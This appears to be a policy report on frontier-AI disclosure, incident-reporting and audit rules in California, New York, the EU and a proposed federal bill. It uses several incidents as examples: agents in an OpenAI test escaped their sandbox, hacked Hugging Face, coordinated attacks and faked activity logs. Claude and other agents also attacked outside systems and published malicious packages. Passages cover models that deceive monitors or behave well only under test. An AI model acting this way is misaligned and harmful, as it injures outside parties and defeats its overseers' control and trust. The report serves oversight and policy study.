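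The AI Safety Index graded nine companies after the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent it to seven independent experts, who graded each company from A+ to F in six areas. The index included the state laws as background but did not assess whether companies complied with them. The table shows the grades for the three areas closest to what developers must publish.

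| Company | Published its own framework | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B– | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | B– |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | B– |
| Meta | Yes | C– | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D– | D |
| Z.ai | No | D– | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D– | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D– |
| Mistral | No | F | F | D– |

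The five companies with frameworks are all American or American-owned. The institute found that they published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached, which suggests the laws had some effect. But the experts found that few frameworks set numerical thresholds, so a reader can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision.

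The experts relied mainly on public documents and survey answers from five of the companies, and the institute could not check whether any of this information was true. A high grade therefore means a company describes good practices, and a public framework by itself can establish little more than that.

Scores also depend heavily on what the assessors count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to score the completeness of model documentation and gave the most weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI scored about 80 per cent on this measure in the same month that the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100. The Transparency Index includes many questions about data, computing and use that the Atlas largely omits. A regulator that wanted to grade companies' reports would first have to decide what the reports are for.

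### Better rules for publication

One remedy for vague frameworks is to let a regulator set their minimum contents. New York has gone furthest towards this. DWT notes that the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act, a broad power that the agency overseeing California's law doesn't have. The department might use this power to specify how much detail each topic needs. It's less certain that the department could also set the thresholds, since the act leaves those to the developer.

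Gallagher wants standards that companies do not write, and compares AI with accounting, where a private nonprofit body writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would define the results it wants and license competing private organisations to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, who favours regulating companies rather than individual models, disagrees. He thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength.

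A rule could meet much of Ball's objection by requiring every threshold to be specific enough for an outsider to test, while letting the company choose where to set it. xAI's 50 per cent limit was specific enough to test, which made an apparent breach visible within a week. A company could still choose a lax threshold, but customers, journalists and legislators could at least see that it was lax.

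Developers could also have to publish information about models they keep internal, as they would under Anthropic's proposal for regular risk reports. The AI Safety Index reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and OpenAI said that the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". SB 53 does not require developers to tell the public about a model during that period.

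*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) divides the information developers should report into four categories: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards surround it, and who is responsible for decisions about it. The paper weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each category, and its list is intended for both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

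### Paperwork, secrets and attackers

Critics of publication rules can point to documents that are long, inconsistent and hard to use. Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 other models and found 947 different section names, 97 of which covered information about how to use a model. A standard template would fix much of this at little cost. Developers can also reuse most of their Californian documents in New York.

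Paperwork can also favour the companies best able to afford it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, but a rival just above it would have to produce the same documents as OpenAI with far fewer staff.

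Some developers may argue that publication requirements are unconstitutional. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj explains that xAI argues the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. Either argument could be used against other AI transparency laws. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets, which weakens the first argument but not the second. OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued and have posted their training-data summaries.

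Some kinds of information would help attackers more than others if published. Naming who can halt a release gives an attacker nothing useful, but a detailed account of which safeguards failed in testing, or of how a company protects its model weights, could show an attacker how to break in. Companies already keep most such details private. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not assess spending on protecting model weights because developers so rarely disclose it. Redacting these details keeps them from attackers but also prevents the public from judging whether the weights are safe, so someone outside the company needs to see the full text.

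## What should developers have to report to the government?

Companies can tell officials things that would be dangerous or damaging to publish. California requires developers to file two kinds of private report: incident reports after something has gone seriously wrong, and regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The state office that receives incident reports said the law did not require OpenAI to file one.

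### How an incident report works

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
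- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable American model, this definition would require the company to report the theft only if someone got hurt.

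A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The word "discovering" leaves some room for delay, because a company still debating whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident can argue that it has not yet discovered one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. An earlier draft allowed 15 days.

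The European deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice and vary with the type of harm.

| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
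| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code allows twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, presumably because it takes longer to trace a death to a model, while a breach may still be under way. If a developer discovered on July 16 that its model had broken into another company's systems, and the event qualified under every rule, its report would be due on July 19 in New York, July 21 in the EU and July 31 in California.

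The Californian report can be short. It must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Signatories of the European Code must also explain the chain of events and the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then file a final report.

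California keeps the reports confidential by exempting them from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't authorize the office to warn other developers that might have the same weakness.

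From 2027, the office must also send the governor and the legislature an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Keeping the companies anonymous will be hard because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviews only one or two incidents in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. It turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August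 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Early accounts had said they were after the answers.

An internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release was mostly responsible for the incident. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, while the incident was under way.

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that OpenAI also told the European AI Office, but doesn't give the date. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

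Californian officials interpreted the law differently. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on outside investigators whose access OpenAI controlled.

#### California's definition

Three of the four events in California's definition require physical injury or enormous losses, and the break-in caused neither. It could qualify only under the fourth, which covers deception and sets several conditions.

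The agents had to have deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so the behaviour could have been a blunt attempt to solve the task by any available means. Investigators later found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability inside a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply.

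The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some degree. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. Both happened here, though with far less damage than the definition requires. The condition also concerns the future risk that an incident demonstrates, which can be serious even if the incident did little harm.

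SB 53 also limits required reports to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

Snow's conclusion and its opposite are both defensible, so OpenAI would have needed expert legal advice to decide whether it had to report one of the most alarming AI incidents of the year.

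#### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as software for screening job applicants. They later added rules for general-purpose models without adapting the definition.

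The definition, read literally, probably excludes the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

The European Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models and the Code of Practice both treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines' examples include "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, also lists cyber offences by models among the risks that developers must address. But neither document binds a court, and it is still unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

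It is also unclear whether the act applies to models that a company has not put on the European market. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident. But GPT-5.6 Sol probably brought the incident within the law, because OpenAI had released it and a model's involvement can be indirect. LawAI adds that once Sol had triggered the duty to report, a report could hardly leave out the internal model.

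#### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill keeps California's four events but drops the injury requirement for two of them. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt.

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a loss of control, but the bill does not define that term. Neither does the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the term to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, and urges the sponsors to say so in the text. A company could argue that it has lost control only when it can no longer shut the model down. The bill also applies only to models above 10^26 operations, so the question about the internal model's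 size would remain.

Even so, this is a much better trigger than California's, because a developer can usually tell within hours that a model has left its sandbox, while estimating the effect on catastrophic risk could take months.

### Other incidents, other gaps

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

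These incidents are even less likely than the Hugging Face break-in to meet California's definition, because without concealment it is hard to show that the models deceived their developer. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic, or similar ones at Meta. The incidents also show a weakness in the federal bill. If "loss of control" means escaping from a sandbox, the bill might not cover a model that could already reach outside systems because its developer had left the sandbox open, even though the attack would be no different for the company it hit.

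In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the European AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

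In both the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside service, yet OpenAI reported only one of them in Europe. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The incidents also differ because Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack on its systems, while the RubyGems incident came to light later. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a reporting law is of little use if developers mainly report incidents that victims have already made public.

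### What should trigger a report?

Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers events like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI has proposed one. It would require developers to report four kinds of event whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or theft
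- a model getting around its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it

Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in both because the agents got around its controls and because they carried out a cyberattack. Anthropic would have had to report its four incidents as cyberattacks, even though its models had not escaped from anything. LawAI's proposal would also cover all general-purpose models made by a frontier developer, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations and those still in training, which would settle whether OpenAI's internal model is covered.

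The definition would still exclude some near misses, in which something dangerous almost happens. For example, an agent might find a way to reach the internet, and an engineer might notice before the agent uses it. Nobody outside the company would be harmed, but the government might want to know, especially if other developers use the same sandbox software. LawAI proposes that developers also report near misses and any other incident that they believe is important for public safety, public health or national security. This relies on the company's judgement, but at least a company could not be punished for failing to report something it honestly considered unimportant.

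California's Office of Emergency Services has defended the existing law by saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Over-reporting is a reasonable concern. The Canary Institute says in its commentary that no networked environment is completely secure, so models may escape from sandboxes often. A small state office could receive hundreds of reports about minor escapes and overlook a serious one.

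Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting a company dealing with an emergency send a brief notice first, then a fuller account once it had resolved the incident or if officials asked. Only the most severe incidents would have very short deadlines. They also argue that legislators can make the list of reportable events longer when a report requires as little as it does under the state laws.

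A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a developer cannot report an incident it never notices. LawAI therefore recommends requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Another remedy is to protect those who report. In aviation, people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss are almost always immune from discipline, which removes much of the reason to keep quiet. The European Code offers some protection by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could also treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

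Even a good reporting system could mislead officials who rely on the number of reports. If reported escapes fell from 50 a year to five, models might have become safer, or training that punishes detected escapes might have taught them to try only when they are unlikely to be caught. To tell which had happened, officials would need to know how closely the company had been watching.

Under all of these rules, the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies. In California, members of the public can also submit reports, though the office doesn't have to review them. SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). The FRONTIER Act would accept reports from the public but contains no protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for telling the government about an incident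 that the company had decided not to report.

These channels may not be enough to show whether companies are complying. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a company sends no reports, the office can't easily tell whether the company had no incidents, had only incidents that didn't qualify, or broke the law. Finding out would require someone with the power to investigate.

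Congress could also address incident reporting in its own bill, separate from other AI regulation. Senator Jerry Moran has proposed this and believes it might win bipartisan support more easily, according to PYMNTS. This would avoid some of the arguments over audits and emergency powers, but Congress would still have to define an incident.

### Regular reports on internal models

Developers file incident reports after something has happened. SB 53 also has them send officials regular summaries of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are supposed to give earlier warning, and they cover models that the public may never see.

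A developer only has to summarize the assessments it chooses to carry out. LawAI notes that a company can therefore limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. OpenAI detected irregular activity among its agents in May. The state could have learned about it from a summary filed that summer, but only if OpenAI had already included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

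California's confidentiality rules are also stricter for these summaries than for incident reports. The office may send an incident report to the federal government, but the statute does not give it the same authority to share the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to justify, because internal models are probably the best source of information about emerging threats to national security, and states often lack the expertise to assess them. The stricter rule protects sensitive information from leaks, but it could also keep a warning from the officials best able to act on it.

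The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by having large developers send their summaries directly to the Commerce Department every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. State attorneys general could request copies. But the bill does not say how thorough the underlying assessments must be, so a company could still limit what the government learned by doing less thorough assessments.

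LawAI would replace California's summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, whether or not the company had already assessed it. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, the company would have to update the state within 24 hours. The state could share the reports with federal agencies, and with other states that had equivalent confidentiality rules.

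### Reporting on automated AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI, for example by having it write code and run experiments, and this internal use may deserve its own report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes quarterly confidential reports to the federal government on how far this has gone. The proposal would apply to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells no products.

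ARI gives three reasons for singling out this activity. First, faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could leave safety standards outdated between scheduled updates. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so the best time to start collecting information is before automation has gone very far. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress or stall, and most of the evidence that could settle the question is held by companies with commercial reasons to keep it private.

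The proposal borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. These companies file a financial report every quarter and a separate notice when something important happens between reports. AI developers would similarly have four business days to report a material change in the automation of their research.

The reports would rely mainly on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of the company's computation devoted to autonomous AI work in each area of research and the share of the AI's output that a person examined. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had replaced. They would also have to report whether people could step in before the AI's work became part of later research, and whether those people had enough time and information to judge it.

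Suppose AI agents use 20 per cent of a company's research computation without supervision in one quarter, and people check one in three of their results. In the next quarter, the agents use 50 per cent and people check one in twenty. No model has escaped and nobody has been hurt, so none of the incident rules would require a report. ARI's filing would show officials that the company was leaving much more of its research to agents and checking a much smaller share of their results.

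These numbers don't measure what the experiments achieve. A company could devote half its computation to autonomous experiments that produce very little, or a small fraction to experiments that lead to a breakthrough. People could also "examine" thousands of results without understanding them, so ARI wants the government to define meaningful oversight in advance. The regulator would have to write detailed measurement rules, because otherwise two companies could calculate the same percentage in quite different ways.

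Most of the information would stay secret. ARI would exempt the filings from freedom-of-information requests and require public summaries only of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would periodically publish combined figures. Developers would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or for failing to keep the records behind their figures, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection matters because the most useful filing would be one admitting that a company's staff could no longer keep up with its AI.

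## Who checks that the reports are true?

A penalty for false statements deters a company only if someone is likely to find out that a statement is false. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check. Illinois will require a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this requirement has "no analog" in the other two states' laws. The audit will cover only whether a company followed its own framework (a compliance audit), not whether its safeguards are good enough (an adequacy assessment).

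### Keeping a promise and being safe

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model's hacking ability and to offer the models best at hacking only to vetted customers. One model scores very high, so the company restricts it. An auditor who compares the framework with the records finds nothing wrong. But the framework has no rule about the computers used for testing, and during the test the model escapes onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The company would pass the compliance audit but fail any serious assessment of whether its framework is adequate.

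A company that promises two rounds of outside testing and carries out only one fails a compliance audit, even if the second round would have found nothing new. Compliance audits therefore give developers another reason to promise little. Adequacy assessments remove that incentive because a framework that promises little counts against the company, but they require someone to decide what is good enough.

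California dropped audits when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, and audits in Illinois will check only compliance. The Illinois attorney general can seek fines of up to $3 million for violations after the first. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, but a company may skip this if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

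The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended. It compares the law with the audits in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Cooley's description of the law is fair, but a procedure can work as intended and still be too weak.

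### The federal bill's two checks

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. The table follows the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | "Large" and "very large" | "Very large" only |
| Who does the work | A competent third party | An organisation with a federal licence |
| What it examines | Whether the developer substantially followed its framework | Whether its safeguards make catastrophic risk acceptable |
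| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department together |
| Limits the developer may impose | On-site review, restrictions on notes and copying | Reasonable, "narrowly tailored" security and confidentiality rules |

The bill calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. An applicant would send a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable safety. An honest applicant could hardly meet the second condition if it is read literally, since nobody yet has a method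 that ensures a frontier model is safe.

Once hired by a developer, the verifier could demand unredacted documents and access to staff and computer systems. It would also cover models the developer uses only internally. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any defects, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the fixes were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that. If it found that a model's safeguards were failing in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, for a possible emergency order.

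Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $2 billion in benefits would pass. If another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the same model would fail. No one can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten. Two competent verifiers could therefore disagree on the same evidence, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

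The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misdescribed its methods, seriously departed from them or lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report defects. It might also lead them to report every conceivable defect, and the Under Secretary would then have to pick out the serious ones.

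Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of system, argues that rules written into law can't keep up with AI, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Injured people or their families could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. Verifiers would therefore be held accountable mainly through their licences. But because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before one exposed its poor checks.

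The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date and asked its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. Its statement appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' comments from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. At least one provision needs clarifying, because the section on compliance audits gives officials a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A later clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing. A company could cite the audit section to withhold what the later clause seems to require.

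### Six days inside OpenAI

No American law yet gives outside investigators a right to enter an AI company. The best evidence of what they could learn comes from an investigation that OpenAI allowed voluntarily. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt describe six days they spent on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August, studying the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

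OpenAI planned one two-day visit, but the investigators made three. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much larger one. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

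The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor who sees only the documents a company has selected can't run such a test, so can't tell whether something important is missing.

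OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, the possibility of a wider pattern, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the models' raw reasoning. The investigators could say publicly whether important material was missing, and they said none was, except where the report noted it.

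OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen the account in advance and had no mandate to confirm it. The outside investigation therefore revealed much about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI's precautions had been good enough.

In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader wrote that no other industry would call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR again. That reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another reader replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when its first access wasn't enough.

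Wijk and colleagues partly concede the criticism. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. While editing, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider whether the report might discourage future invitations.

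METR has proposed that companies routinely log incidents in which their agents misbehave, and that the most serious incidents get a deeper investigation into what drove the behaviour and how it arose. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

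AVERI has suggested grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest grade would cover the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest would cover checks strong enough to support a treaty. METR's investigation would be hard to grade this way because METR had deep access on a few questions and none on the rest.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

A commercial auditor depends on its clients for income and access. Under the Illinois law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor. The federal bill bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. For licensed verifiers, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. None of this stops a company from quietly replacing a strict firm with a more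 lenient one.

The small number of developers makes the conflict of interest worse. A verifier might have only one or two clients and could hardly afford to lose one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies.

Government assignment would break this link. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an official would choose a qualified evaluator for each developer. The evaluator's next contract would then depend on the government's opinion of its work. But the official might prefer evaluators that are lenient, cheap or politically friendly, and a badly chosen one could gain access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

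The July bill has no general system for assigning verifiers, but one of its powers comes close. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding, and the text doesn't require the verifier the developer hired to do it. If officials regularly sent a second verifier of their own choosing, they could see whether the first had been too generous. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported.

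An evaluator chosen by the government would still need guaranteed access. Under the July text, a developer that withheld records from a verifier could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limits on its access. That is far more than METR had. But the developer could still impose "reasonable" security rules, and a dispute over what is reasonable might outlast the six months between reports. The bill gives the Under Secretary 30 days to settle disputes over redactions in published assessments. A similar or shorter deadline for disputes over access would largely solve this problem.

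### Finding enough qualified people

Even with complete access, three people could not have read all the evidence at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the humans did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

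The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no outright lies, but they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. Using a different company's model would have reduced that risk.

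Few organisations can do this work, and the FRONTIER Act includes measures for a long-term shortage. It would let verifiers subcontract specialised tasks and require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence. The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If no qualified organisation applied, the adequacy assessments would never start.

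The office issuing the licences would also need enough expertise to tell a rigorous verifier from one that merely presents itself well. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered", with fewer resources than the sponsors' earlier draft would have given to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body.

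Evaluators with deep access also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers found a researcher's badly secured application, persuaded an AI agent running on it to reveal a key to a developer's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first because it was used to running large experiments. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems while a flaw exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results, some from models that were supposed to have tighter protection. METR believes the attackers never found the flaw. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

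These attacks support the companies' case for on-site review and limits on copying. They also suggest that security should be a condition of a verifier's licence, since a company can use an evaluator's weak security as a reason to refuse access. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set rules for submitting reports securely, but its list of what an applicant's plan must contain omits how the applicant would protect a developer's secrets.

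### Models that interfere with the evidence

Unlike financial accounts, an AI agent might itself deceive the person checking it. A model that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently in ordinary use, so an evaluator would learn little about the risk from a good result.

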